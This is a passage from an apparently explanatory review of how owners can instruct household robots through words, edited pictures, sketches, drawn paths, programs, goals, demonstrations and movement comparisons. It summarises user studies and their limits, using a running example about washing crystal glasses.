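Exact placement is also difficult because phrases like "on the left" and "at the front" each rule out only half of the remaining positions. Suppose an owner wants a vase in one particular spot, to the nearest centimetre, on a shelf 80 centimetres wide and 30 deep. There are 2,400 possible positions, so she would need about 11 such halvings ($\log_2 2400 \approx 11.2$) to identify the spot. Saying "12 centimetres from the left edge and 4 from the front" would be shorter and exact. A program could use those numbers directly, but few people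 measure their shelves, and a VLA that has never trained on distances could make little use of them.

Some results are hard to describe even with measurements. Ai and colleagues give the example of a cleanly folded T-shirt, which most people would recognise at once but struggle to define. They use it to explain why they added pictures to the prompt.

Long tasks require a lot of talking. In Ai and colleagues' work, coached tasks took up to five minutes, and an owner who had to supervise her robot that closely every morning might as well do the task herself. Putting away 30 objects could take 30 sentences, unless she can think of a rule that covers many of them, like the one TidyBot's language model generated for clothes. If she writes all the instructions in advance, she doesn't have to watch the robot, but she has to imagine the finished kitchen and describe it completely. Mahadevan and colleagues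 compared written instructions with edited pictures for this kind of job.

Words work best for instructions about something that nobody can see in the room. "Keep the crystal on the top shelf until the baby stops crawling, then put it back" takes a few seconds to say. A picture could show the top shelf, but it would be much harder to show how long the crystal should stay there.

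## Instructing a robot with images, sketches and pointing

Pictures suit the instructions that are hardest to put into words, such as which of three similar vases to move and exactly where to put it. An owner can show both with one gesture by dragging the vase to its new place in a photo of her shelf. If the shelf is 80 centimetres wide and spans 400 pixels in the photo, each pixel covers 2 millimetres, which is much finer than she can point with a finger.

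As Mahadevan and colleagues point out, an image from the robot's camera already shows the things the robot will handle, so the robot doesn't have to match a noun to something in the room. But the image is two-dimensional, so a spot that appears just above the counter could be at the back of the counter or in mid-air, and the robot needs other information to tell which.

### How ImageInThat works

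Mahadevan and colleagues' system, ImageInThat, lets a person instruct a robot by rearranging a picture of the kitchen. In the version for real kitchens, a general model, GPT-4o, first lists the objects and fixtures that the camera image seems to contain. Objects are things the robot can move, while fixtures, such as cabinets, stay in place but can open and close. A detection program then finds each item and draws a box around it. A second program traces each object's exact outline, called a mask, so that the software can cut the object out of the picture. A third fills in the background behind it.

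Fixtures take more preparation, because the software needs a background picture for every combination of open and closed doors. Two cabinets require four pictures, but ten would require 1,024 ($2^{10}$). The team took these pictures in advance. They also tried an image model that turns a picture of a closed cabinet into one of it open, though the generated interior might not show what the owner keeps there.

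Suppose she wants the robot to put an orange in a bowl and the bowl in a cabinet. She drags the orange onto the bowl, clicks the cabinet to open it, drags the bowl inside and clicks again to close the door. Each change adds a small picture to a left-to-right timeline. Dragging the same object again adjusts the current step instead of creating a new one. She can also copy or delete steps. Each picture highlights what has changed and fades the rest, and she can play the difference between two steps as a short animation.

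Because the picture is flat, she can only put the orange on top of the bowl, and she may wonder whether the robot will understand that it goes inside. GPT-4o therefore writes a caption for each step, such as "Move the orange from the counter into the bowl." If the caption is wrong, she can correct it, and the picture changes to match.

The system can also suggest what to do next. When she selects the orange, lines run from it to likely destinations, such as the sink or the bowl, and she can click a line to move the orange there. She can also ask for possible next steps and accept or reject them, or type a broad request such as "wash the dishes", which the model breaks into pictured steps. Dragging works immediately, but these suggestions and typed requests take tens of seconds.

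The timeline lets the user review the whole plan before the robot touches anything, a confirmation step that many robot systems skip. Most of what she sees is her own editing, so the captions are a better check, because they show how a model has interpreted her edits.

### Ten people in four simulated kitchens

Mahadevan and colleagues compared ImageInThat with typing. Ten people, aged 26 on average, used both methods to give instructions for four tasks in simulated kitchens: organising a pantry, sorting fruit, cooking a stir-fry and washing dishes. To keep the comparison clean, the team removed the captions and typed requests from ImageInThat, and built a text version whose timeline held sentences. In both versions, each step could involve only one object. The team wrote an ideal list of steps beforehand and counted errors by comparing each person's steps with it.

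| Average per task, except usability | Pictures | Typed text |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 110.8 seconds | 363.9 seconds |
| All errors | 2.26 | 2.55 |
| Missed steps | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| Confidence that a robot would understand (1 to 7) | 6.42 | 4.71 |
| Usability score (0 to 100) | 87.75 | 61.75 |

The paper reports a time saving of 64.8%, but its two averages imply about 70%. The difference might come from averaging the savings another way, such as task by task.

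The total number of errors didn't differ significantly, but people missed fewer steps with pictures (p < 0.05). The second result is less certain than it looks, because the test treated 38 pairs of results as independent when they came from ten people who each contributed about four. It is still plausible, because people who typed had to remember where everything would be after each step, which one participant compared to "a game of blindfolded chess", whereas with pictures they could see it.

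Mahadevan and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the best case for pictures with the worst case for text. Typing every step is slow, and people would often rather speak. A general model could also have expanded a short request into steps, as the full version of ImageInThat does. The tasks included duplicate objects and exact placements, which are awkward to describe. The study is good evidence that dragging works better than typing when someone has to spell out every move, but it doesn't show whether pictures work better than a spoken sentence to a capable robot.

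No robot carried out the participants' instructions, so the confidence ratings show only that people expected a robot to understand them. The team separately tested, on a small scale, how well a robot would have understood the instructions.

### From the pictures to the robot's movements

A robot needs a program to carry out the changes shown in ImageInThat's pictures. Mahadevan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write it, giving the model the sequence of pictures, data about the objects' positions and a short list of skills, such as pick, place and turn on the tap. They ran the model ten times on each of four tasks and checked the programs.

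The model succeeded all ten times at putting a red apple in a white bowl and all ten times at sorting three apples into two bowls. It succeeded eight times at putting a bowl in the sink, placing an orange in it and washing the fruit, and seven times at stacking one doughnut on a plate that held another.

Even these scores slightly overstate how well the program did. In six of the ten washing runs, it also moved a second orange into a second bowl, which nobody had asked for. Only two runs counted as failures, so at least four of the eight successes included this extra action. In three of the doughnut runs, the program rearranged some spoons. Moving extra objects would matter more to an owner if they were fragile, such as crystal glasses.

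When the scene contained several similar objects, the program often defaulted to the first one on its list, such as "plate 1", even though the owner's drag had shown which plate she meant. The translation into code can also lose the exact position. In the team's demonstration on a real arm, the placing skill used a description of an object in words to find somewhere to put things. If the owner had dragged a vase to a particular spot on the shelf, the robot might have received little more than "shelf".

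These faults come from the translation rather than from the use of pictures. The team used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and left the captions out of its instructions, so a newer model given the captions would probably do better.

### A picture of the finished scene

A robot could also work directly from the picture, without a program. Researchers had already trained policies on goal images, which are photos of how the finished scene should look. The policy compares the goal image with the current camera view and acts to make them match. The edited pictures from ImageInThat could in principle serve as goal images, but Mahadevan and colleagues warn that cut-outs with the wrong size or perspective would probably look unlike anything such a policy had trained on.

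To use a goal image, someone has to produce a picture of a result that doesn't exist yet. A robot's owner could photograph her kitchen when it is tidy, or an image model could generate the picture, as one does for π0.7. The picture also includes details she doesn't care about, such as the light from the window or a newspaper on the counter, and the robot may try to reproduce them.

A hand-drawn sketch leaves out most of the detail in a photo. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to work from line drawings of the finished scene. Drawing one for each of their 80,000 recordings would have taken far too long, so they drew 500 by hand and used them, along with an existing collection of drawings, to train a network to turn photos into sketches. The network then converted the last frame of every recording into a sketch.

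The team tested the robot with five to nine irrelevant objects on the counter. With a sketch, it left objects an average of 4.78 pixels from where they should have been in the camera image, compared with 7.95 for a policy that used goal photos. The photo policy kept picking things up and putting them down again in 67% of trials, compared with 13% for the sketch policy. Sketches also helped when words were ambiguous, for example when the request mentioned an orange and there were several. The average error in those cases was 4.45 pixels with a sketch and 8.03 with words.

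The results depend partly on how people draw. Observers rated them nearly 7 out of 7 when people traced the sketch over a photo, but only about 4 when they drew it freehand. Tracing is easy to offer on a tablet, so the weaker results from freehand sketches needn't be a serious obstacle.

The sketch policy was much worse than the language policy at standing cans and bottles upright. It put them in roughly the right place but didn't stand them up, apparently without detecting that the drawing showed them standing. The word "upright" was a clearer instruction than a small difference in outline. The sketch policy also occasionally performed the wrong skill because it was biased towards some of those it had trained on, so using pictures instead of words doesn't necessarily avoid a robot's biases.

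### Drawing the movement

A picture of the finished scene doesn't show how to get there. Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches*, had people draw the route of the robot's hand on the camera image. Their system, RT-Trajectory, uses circles to mark where the gripper should close and open, and the colour of the line to show progress over time. A second version also uses colour for height:

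$$\text{height value} = \frac{h - h_{\min}}{h_{\max} - h_{\min}}$$

Here $h$ is the height of the hand at that moment, and $h_{\min}$ and $h_{\max}$ are its lowest and highest values. A hand halfway between the two gets a value of 0.5.

The training paths took almost no work to produce, because each recording already contained the hand's position at every moment, and the software only had to project those positions onto the camera image. The team then tried seven skills that weren't in the training data, such as folding a towel, picking something up from a chair and placing fruit in a tall bowl.

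| Form of instruction | Success on unfamiliar skills |
|---|---|
| Words, with RT-2 | 11.1% |
| Words, with the older RT-1 | 16.7% |
| Photo of the finished scene | 26% |
| Drawn path | 50% |
| Drawn path with height | 67% |

A drawn path can make an unfamiliar task look familiar. The policy has not been trained on the instruction to fold a towel, but the movement is much like picking something up and putting it down, which it has practised thousands of times. A flat drawing leaves out height, and adding it gained another 17 points. Without it, the robot had trouble working out how high to reach for the object on the chair.

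The researchers drew the test paths themselves, and an owner might not draw them as well. Newer policies also understand unusual requests far better than RT-1 and RT-2 did, so drawn paths probably have less of an advantage over words now. But a path can still help with a robot's limited ability as well as show what its owner prefers. If the robot fails, the owner can draw a different path and try again straight away, whereas the manufacturer would have to collect data and retrain it.

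More recent systems let the person and the robot work on the same drawing. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a VLA that predicts a path of up to five points before it moves. In one test, the table held a clean bowl and a dirty one, and the robot was told only to pick up the bowl. The model drew a path to one of them, and a person then tried to redirect it to the other. Drawing a new path succeeded 75% of the time, 33 percentage points more often than giving an instruction in the person's own words, but with only 15 trials, that difference amounts to about five of them.

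In *Action-Sketcher* (Tan, Co and colleagues, 2026), the robot breaks a request such as "Clean the objects on the table" into subtasks and marks each one on the camera image with points, boxes and arrows. A person can correct the marks before the robot acts on them. A written list of subtasks offers much the same chance to object, but a box on the image shows clearly when the robot has chosen the wrong glass.

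Sketches can also direct a whole robot around a room. *AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which someone draws a route or an area on a photo, optionally adding words. The software divides the drawing into segments and turns each into a command, such as going forward, turning or covering an area. In simulation, the full system completed 60.9% of tasks, compared with 32.1% without the sketch and 59.4% without the user's words. Words had little to add to commands like these, so the result doesn't show how well a sketch would convey someone's preferences about how to wash dishes.

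AnyUser completed fewer tasks when the sketch was long. It completed 74.6% of tasks when the sketch had at most two corners and 46.7% when it had six or more. It chose the right command for each segment about equally often in both cases, but small errors accumulated along the way.

The team also had 32 people instruct real robots to mop around a table and to wipe part of another table without touching a cup. The robots completed 90.0% of tasks for people aged 65 to 80, 93.8% for people who had agreed not to speak, and 85.7% for people who were uncomfortable with technology, compared with 96.4% for a control group. On average, people took about 50 to 68 seconds to give an instruction. The results are encouraging for people who can't use a voice interface, but each group had only seven to ten members, and a healthy volunteer who stays silent may draw more easily than someone who has lost her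 speech after a stroke.

### Picking out one particular cup

Sometimes the owner doesn't care about the route and only wants the robot to use the right object. "Bring my cup" is clear to anyone who lives with her, but a robot can't identify her cup from its general training, and it is hard to describe a cup well enough to distinguish it from two similar ones.

Lee, Mo and Han (2026), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, solve this with about five photos of the cup. When the request comes, a detector finds every cup in view. The software compares each of them with each photo, and every photo casts a vote for the cup it most resembles:

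$$b^* = \arg\max_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big[\,i = \arg\max_j \cos(e_j, z_k)\,\big]$$

Here $e_j$ is a numerical summary of cup $j$, $z_k$ is the same kind of summary of photo $k$, and the cosine measures how similar they are. The term in brackets is 1 if cup $i$ is photo $k$'s best match and 0 if it isn't. If four of the five photos best match the cup by the kettle and one matches the cup by the sink, the robot picks the cup by the kettle.

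The software then tints that cup red in the camera image and changes the instruction from "my cup" to "the red cup". A tracking program keeps the tint on the cup as it moves. The policy needs no retraining, because it can already pick up a red cup. The tracking adds only 0.02 seconds to each step.

In tests on a real arm running π0.5, the robot had to pick out the user's object from a set of three similar ones. Without help, it chose correctly 30.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. Adding a written description or a specially trained word for the object raised this to between 40% and 45%, and the tint raised it to 80.0%. When the robot also had to place the object somewhere, the tint raised success from 18.8% to 58.8%.

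Lee and colleagues also tried other marks in simulation, using the older π0. The policy succeeded 83.5% of the time with the tint, but only 28% to 36% of the time with points, arrows or numbered labels. They explain that a point or an arrow shows where to act, whereas the tint marks the same object throughout the task. That may be right, but the policy's training data also presumably contained many red objects and few arrows. RT-Trajectory and MolmoAct worked well with drawn paths after training on them, so the result mainly shows which marks a policy can use without being trained on them.

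About half of the failures on the real arm occurred because the robot tinted different objects in different camera images. It might tint her cup in one image and her husband's in another where the view was partly blocked. In the other half, the robot tinted the right object but fumbled the movement. Making the tint consistent across cameras should fix much of the mismatch, but more photos of the cup won't help with the fumbled movements.

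The owner has to take the photos only once, and they remain useful until she breaks the cup or gives it away. The photos show which cup is hers, but not how she wants it washed.

### Force, timing, conditions and reasons

A photo of clean crystal on a shelf looks the same whether the robot washed the glasses in the sink or the dishwasher. A timeline can distinguish the two, because one of its pictures would show a glass in the sink. But neither a still picture nor a drawn path shows how firmly to hold the stem. Gu and colleagues add that users can't mark the parts of a drawn path that the robot must follow strictly, such as a stretch close to something fragile. If the owner drew a wide detour around her crystal, the robot would treat it as a rough guide.

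Pictures convey the order of steps better than their duration. ImageInThat's timeline shows that the pan goes into the sink before the plates, but not that it should soak for 20 minutes. Conditions are even harder to convey, because a picture depicts only one state of the kitchen, while "If the dishwasher is full, wash the plates by hand" covers two. A user could make a timeline for each, but the robot would still need a rule for choosing between them.

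A picture also leaves out her reasons. Suppose she drags a vase back from the edge of a shelf because the cat jumps up there. The robot can copy the move exactly and still leave a candlestick where the cat will knock it off. If she adds "because of the cat", a general model has a good chance of working out that the candlestick should move too.

ImageInThat and AnyUser both accept words alongside pictures, which seems sensible. Mahadevan and colleagues tested words and pictures separately, so their study doesn't show how much people gain from combining them.

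## Programs, demonstrations and comparisons that a robot can reuse

When an owner drags her crystal glasses to the sink in a picture, she tells the robot what to do with one evening's dishes. If she wants it to wash the glasses by hand from now on, it has to store an instruction and apply it when she isn't there. She can write the instruction as a program, show the robot the movement, or choose between movements the robot proposes. Each method takes more effort at the start than a spoken command. That effort is worthwhile only if the stored instruction still works when the kitchen has changed, and if she can find and correct it when it doesn't.

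### Writing a rule for the dishes

In end-user programming, people without professional programming skills program the robots they use. *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (Porfirio, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) lists three traditional ways of doing this on a screen. With blocks, the user drags labelled pieces such as "go to the kitchen" into a column, and the robot carries them out from top to bottom. With flows, the user draws boxes joined by arrows that show what the robot should do next in each case. With trigger-action rules, the user writes separate "if this happens, do that" statements, as many people already do for smart lights.

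Suppose a couple have agreed to wash their crystal in the sink at weekends and in the dishwasher on weekdays. Their program could be this short:

```
when dinner is over:
    for each dirty item on the counter:
        if the item is crystal and today is Saturday or Sunday:
            wash the item in the sink
        otherwise:
            put the item in the dishwasher
```

The program covers every evening of the year, and adding Friday takes a few seconds. But its "otherwise" branch also sends the cast-iron pan to the dishwasher, and its condition works only if the robot can tell crystal from ordinary glass. The washing skill could also run its usual routine instead of following the instruction.

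Trigger-action rules can also conflict. The couple might write one rule that puts any dirty glass in the dishwasher and another that washes crystal in the sink at weekends. On Saturday both rules apply to a dirty crystal glass, and nothing specifies which one the robot should follow. In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people programmed a simulated household robot in several ways. Of those who made mistakes with trigger-action rules, 32.5% had written rules that conflicted and 30.0% had left out a rule the task needed.

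### What people do when they program a robot

Tabula is a tablet tool for programming a robot on the spot. The user says what she wants, then draws the robot's route on a floor plan. If she says "put the groceries in the kitchen" and draws a line from the garage to the kitchen, the software infers that the robot must pick up the groceries in the garage and put them in a kitchen cabinet. To add a condition, she makes a second recording that branches off the route and begins with a trigger such as "when I arrive".

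Stegner, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming*, trained 21 people to use the robot programming tool Tabula with 26 minutes of videos. The participants then wrote programs for a robot to put away a toy, bring in groceries and direct party guests to the kitchen or bathroom, and finished with a task of their own. They gave Tabula a respectable usability score of 69.9 out of 100, although no real robot ran their programs.

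Tabula has users give the whole request first and draw the route afterwards. Eleven participants would have preferred to go step by step, and some of them found Tabula's order backwards. One wanted to send the robot to the garage, tell it to take the groceries, and only then draw the path to the kitchen.

Participants disagreed about the steps that the software added. Eleven praised them and 13 complained of losing control; four did both. Some doubted that a robot would know where things belong, and five wanted more control over its exact position or route. Of the seven participants who knew no programming language, only one liked the added steps. Seven people are too few to settle anything, but it would be a problem if the steps appealed least to the people they are meant to help.

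Many users relied on the finished list of steps to see how Tabula had interpreted their input. Six wanted to redo a program after reading the list. Four wanted to be able to edit a recording instead of having to delete it and start again.

In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) report that people also tend to describe tasks as a linear sequence of steps. They recruited 61 people online to type an instruction for a simulated hospital robot and then build the same task from ready-made actions. About half received a set task with two goals that could be met in either order: the patient must have ibuprofen and the doctor must have an X-ray file. The others chose their own task. Only one person in each group, about 3%, used a conditional such as "if". Most people also included steps the robot could have inferred, such as walking to an object before picking it up.

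*Capturing and Shaping Human-Robot Intent Expression* (2026), a short paper on what appears to be the same study, concludes that robots may have to infer a task's branches because users seldom state them. The paper calls this conclusion preliminary, and it should be treated that way because the set task contained no condition, which gave users little reason to say "if". Household rules often contain conditions, so a robot should ask when a rule applies before storing it.

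People's words were also an unreliable guide to the order of steps. On the set task, 76.7% of people used words such as "then", although the goals had no order. Among the 30 people who chose their own task, 22 used a word suggesting either a fixed or a flexible order, but only 13 later arranged any of their steps to match.

### Removing the steps that don't matter

Li and Porfirio built Distill to extract the essential part of such an instruction. The user describes the task in words and then lists the steps. The software removes every step that a later one implies. For each remaining step, the user decides whether she wants that particular action or only its result. Finally, she marks which steps can happen in any order.

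Suppose the owner lists six steps: go to the counter, pick up the crystal glass, carry it to the sink, wash it by hand, carry it to the cupboard and put it on the top shelf. The robot can't wash the glass at the sink without fetching it, so the software keeps only "wash it by hand" and "put it on the top shelf". Then it asks whether a clean glass is enough. If she says yes, the robot may use the dishwasher. If she says no, the robot treats hand-washing as part of the request.

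To see whether shorter instructions work better, Li and Porfirio used planning software to compute every action the robot would need to carry them out, both in the original hospital and after moving objects around. These are the averages for the set task.

| Number of steps | As the user wrote it | After filtering | After the user chose between actions and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the instruction | 9.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
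| In the robot's plan, objects in place | 22.3 | 20.1 | 19.1 |
| In the robot's plan, objects moved | 25.1 | 19.6 | 17.8 |

The user's extra steps did little harm while objects stayed in place, but once the objects moved, those steps sent the robot to places it no longer needed to visit. A robot told to go to room 1201 and hand the patient her medicine would go to the room even if it had just passed her in the corridor. Most of the improvement in the robot's plans came from filtering. For people who had chosen their own tasks, the whole process shortened the plans from 11.5 steps to 9.5 after objects moved.

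Filtering can't correct a wrong instruction. The table covers only the 21 of 28 people whose steps achieved both goals, and Distill would have passed the other seven people's mistakes on to the robot. Filtering can also remove steps that matter. Among people with their own tasks, 40% restored at least one step Distill had removed. One participant in the other group explained that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me".

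Programs should get shorter as robots get better at planning, because more of the steps will be redundant. A good planner won't need to be told to walk to the counter, for example. People will still need to specify "by hand", because a planner can't derive it from the goal of having a clean glass.

### Stating only the goal

Ayalew and colleagues went further and let people leave out the steps from the start. In their Goal-MDP method, the user states goals, such as "the toy is in the playroom", and gives each a high, medium or low priority. The software turns these priorities into rewards of 5, 3 and 1. It then works out what the robot should do in every situation using reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding the actions that earn the most reward. MDP stands for Markov decision process, a mathematical description of the possible situations, actions and rewards.

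Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.92. A high-priority goal three steps away is therefore worth $5 \times 0.92^3 \approx 3.9$ now, more than a medium-priority goal that the robot could achieve immediately.

The study randomly assigned 409 people to one of four methods and gave each person three of ten household tasks, such as delivering coffee to someone who might be in any room. If a task had a random starting point, a program counted as correct only if it worked from all five starting points the team tried.

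| Method | Correct programs | Average number of blocks | Usability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in order | 72.4% | 6.2 | 67.9 |
| Trigger-action rules | 67.9% | 10.2 | 68.9 |
| Goals only | 59.9% | 2.8 | 61.6 |
| Goals, situations and actions | 50.7% | 8.7 | 54.5 |

People wrote correct programs significantly less often with goals than with steps in order (p = 0.010), so Ayalew and colleagues are too generous in describing performance with goals as similar to that with the two older methods. Goals didn't save time either, as all four methods took about five minutes per task. Goals did beat trigger-action rules when the robot had to find a toy that could be in any room, because one goal covers every room, while rules have to cover each possibility.

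People's habit of thinking in steps led to errors here too. In 34% of the incorrect goal-only programs, the user had listed every stage of the task as a separate goal. Another 20% failed because the simulated robot could sense only the room it was in and remembered nothing. To have the kitchen cleared of toys, the user had to state a goal the robot could observe from the room it was in. A robot with a memory wouldn't need this, so a newer system might well score higher.

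The main danger of giving the robot a goal for the crystal is that it may meet the goal in the wrong way. "The glasses are clean and on the top shelf" would allow it to use the dishwasher. The owner has to realise that the goal must include her washing method, and little in a three-block program would remind her of this.

### Revising a plan before it runs

An owner could also let a general model write the program and then correct it herself. In *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), the user types a request and GPT-5.1 turns it into a plan for two robot arms. She can open each large step, such as picking something up and placing it elsewhere, to see the small movements inside. A simulation then shows what would happen, including whether a bowl released over the edge of a bin would fall in or out. She can rephrase the request, reorder the steps or type a new position for an object,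 and run the simulation again. The system keeps earlier versions in case an edit makes things worse.

Thirty-five people used three versions of the system to set a table, prepare a snack or clear a table. One version had all the features, one showed the large steps but didn't allow editing, and one showed no plan at all. Participants rated control at 3.50 on average with the full version and 3.15 with no plan (p = 0.007), and transparency at 4.77 and 4.34 (p = 0.026). Showing only the large steps made no significant difference to either rating.

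Participants revised their plans more often with the full version, 6.9 times on average compared with 3.7, but they didn't complete more of the task or find the system more usable. They also reported more mental and physical work than with the plan they could only read (37.9 compared with 29.9). The ratings measure how much control people felt they had, but they probably had more actual control too, because typing a new position changes where the arm goes.

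The extra work was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task, where the model's positions were usually good enough. This suggests hiding the detail until the user wants it, since an owner may want to place a vase to the centimetre but not mind where the spoons go.

Six participants complained that similar requests produced different plans. This is a good reason to store a plan that worked, rather than store the request and have the model reinterpret it each evening. But a stored plan that contains exact positions could go wrong, as the unfiltered hospital instructions did, as soon as someone moves the bowl. An owner would want to save the step ("put the bowl in the sink") and have the robot find the positions each time.

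A robot's program should also be easier to correct if the first draft resembles what the user might have written. Porfirio and colleagues had four language models turn short commands into lists of actions, then compared these with 40 lists that people had made for household tasks. The largest model tended to match people best. The team wanted to make the lists easier to correct but hasn't tested whether they are.

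### Showing the robot how

Programs work well for specifying which glasses to handle and when, but poorly for specifying how a hand should move. A demonstration can capture the path, speed and wrist angle without the owner having to describe them. She might steer the robot remotely or guide its arm through the movement by hand. Participants in Yang and colleagues' study expected to feel more in control of a robot they had taught this way than of one programmed by its manufacturer.

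A robot can learn to copy the demonstrations directly, though in the LIBERO-PeRM tests this took many recordings and worked much less well in new layouts. It can also use demonstrations to estimate what the person was trying to achieve. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe her aims as a reward, a score for each possible movement $\xi$:

$$R(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

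Each $\phi$ measures one feature of the movement, such as its distance from a laptop or how upright it keeps a cup. Each weight $w$ represents how much the person cares about that feature. The robot looks for weights that make her demonstrations score well compared with other movements she could have made. The robot can then use these weights in another room, because it can measure the distance from a laptop anywhere.

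People giving demonstrations can't attend to everything at once. Someone guiding a mug of coffee across a table may be careful to avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug passes to another person. The robot could wrongly conclude that the demonstrator doesn't care about that distance. An earlier method by the same team detected such neglected features from how they varied across the recordings, then asked for more demonstrations from the person who had already struggled to attend to them.

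### Choosing between two movements

Comparisons ask less of her. The robot shows two movements, and she picks the one she prefers. The usual model assumes that she is more likely to pick the movement with the higher reward, but sometimes doesn't:

$$P(\text{picks } B) = \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose a robot is carrying a crystal glass past the tap. Movement A is fast and passes close to the tap, so it scores 3 for speed and 1 for clearance. Movement B is slow and keeps well away, so it scores 1 for speed and 3 for clearance. The robot considers two kinds of owner equally likely. A hurried owner gives speed a weight of 0.8 and clearance 0.2, while a careful owner gives speed 0.2 and clearance 0.8.

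For the careful owner, A is worth $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.4$ and B is worth $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3 = 2.6$. She would pick B about 77% of the time, and the hurried owner would about 23% of the time. If the robot's owner picks B, the probability that she is careful rises from 50% to 77%. The robot's estimate of her weight for clearance, averaged over the two possibilities, rises from 0.50 to $0.77 \times 0.8 + 0.23 \times 0.2 \approx 0.66$, and her weight for speed falls to 0.34. A second choice like this one would bring the weights to 0.75 and 0.25.

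A single choice reveals little, so it matters which pairs the robot shows. Merker and colleagues' robot keeps what it learned about the features the user demonstrated well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. It then picks the pair whose answer should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. It also tells the user what it is unsure about, such as distance from a person, and asks her to focus on that.

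In simulation, starting from this corrected estimate raised the robot's reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions, compared with starting from everything in the demonstrations. Twelve people then answered questions about carrying a mug. The corrected estimate and the explanations each made the robot's learning significantly more accurate, and combining them helped more. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the team had told participants what to aim for, so the study shows how well people can convey a preference they were given rather than their own.

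In some simulations, questions focused on one feature helped at first and then made the robot worse. It learned how important distance from the person was but not how to balance this against the laptop. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named, while another liked being the one to balance the features.

To compare effort, Merker and colleagues used ratings from an earlier study in which 12 other people had guided a robot's arm. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for people comparing movements on a screen and 31.7 for people guiding the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for guiding, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.205). With physical demand left out, the two were nearly equal. Comparisons seem to reduce the owner's physical effort more than the attention she has to give, but that could still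 be reason enough to use them if she can't move a robot's arm at all.

The screen is also there for safety. A robot has to propose some bad movements to learn what an owner dislikes, and trying them with real crystal could break it.

### Finding and changing what the robot has stored

These forms of instruction differ most after the first day. The judgements below rest partly on the studies and partly on how each form works.

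| Form | Effort for the owner | Precision | Reuse | Inspecting and changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in order | Moderate; she must foresee the steps | Exact about order | Suffers when objects move, unless someone removes needless steps | Easy to read and edit |
| Trigger-action rules | Many blocks | Exact about conditions | Applies whenever the event recurs | Each rule is easy to read, but conflicts are hard to spot |
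| Goals | Few blocks, but easy to get wrong | Exact about the result, open about the method | Copes well with changed surroundings | Easy to read, but the robot's actions are harder to predict |
| Demonstrations | Physical work, often repeated | Detailed about movement, except where her attention lapsed | Good if the robot learns weights, weaker if it copies | She can replay a recording but can't easily edit what the robot learned |
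| Comparisons | Little physical work, many choices | Rough at first, finer with more choices | Applies wherever the same features matter | She can read named weights, but usually changes them by choosing again |

If the owner changes her mind about the dishes, she only has to delete "Saturday or Sunday" from the program. In the example with the tap, an owner who had picked the careful movement ten times would have to pick the fast one ten times just to make the two weights equal again. A designer could let old choices fade, as AdaHome does with old requests, or show her the weights as sliders. Neither remedy is available for a policy trained directly on her demonstrations, because it contains no number labelled "clearance". She would have to watch the robot work to find out what the policy had learned, and record new demonstrations to change it.

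Combining these forms looks more promising than using any one alone. The program could specify that crystal goes in the sink at weekends, and a few comparisons could set how the robot carries it there. If one of the couple wonders on a Saturday why the dishwasher is half empty, he can read the program's line about weekends and change it. If the robot had stored the rule only as weights in a network, he could not read it and would have to ask someone who remembered teaching it.
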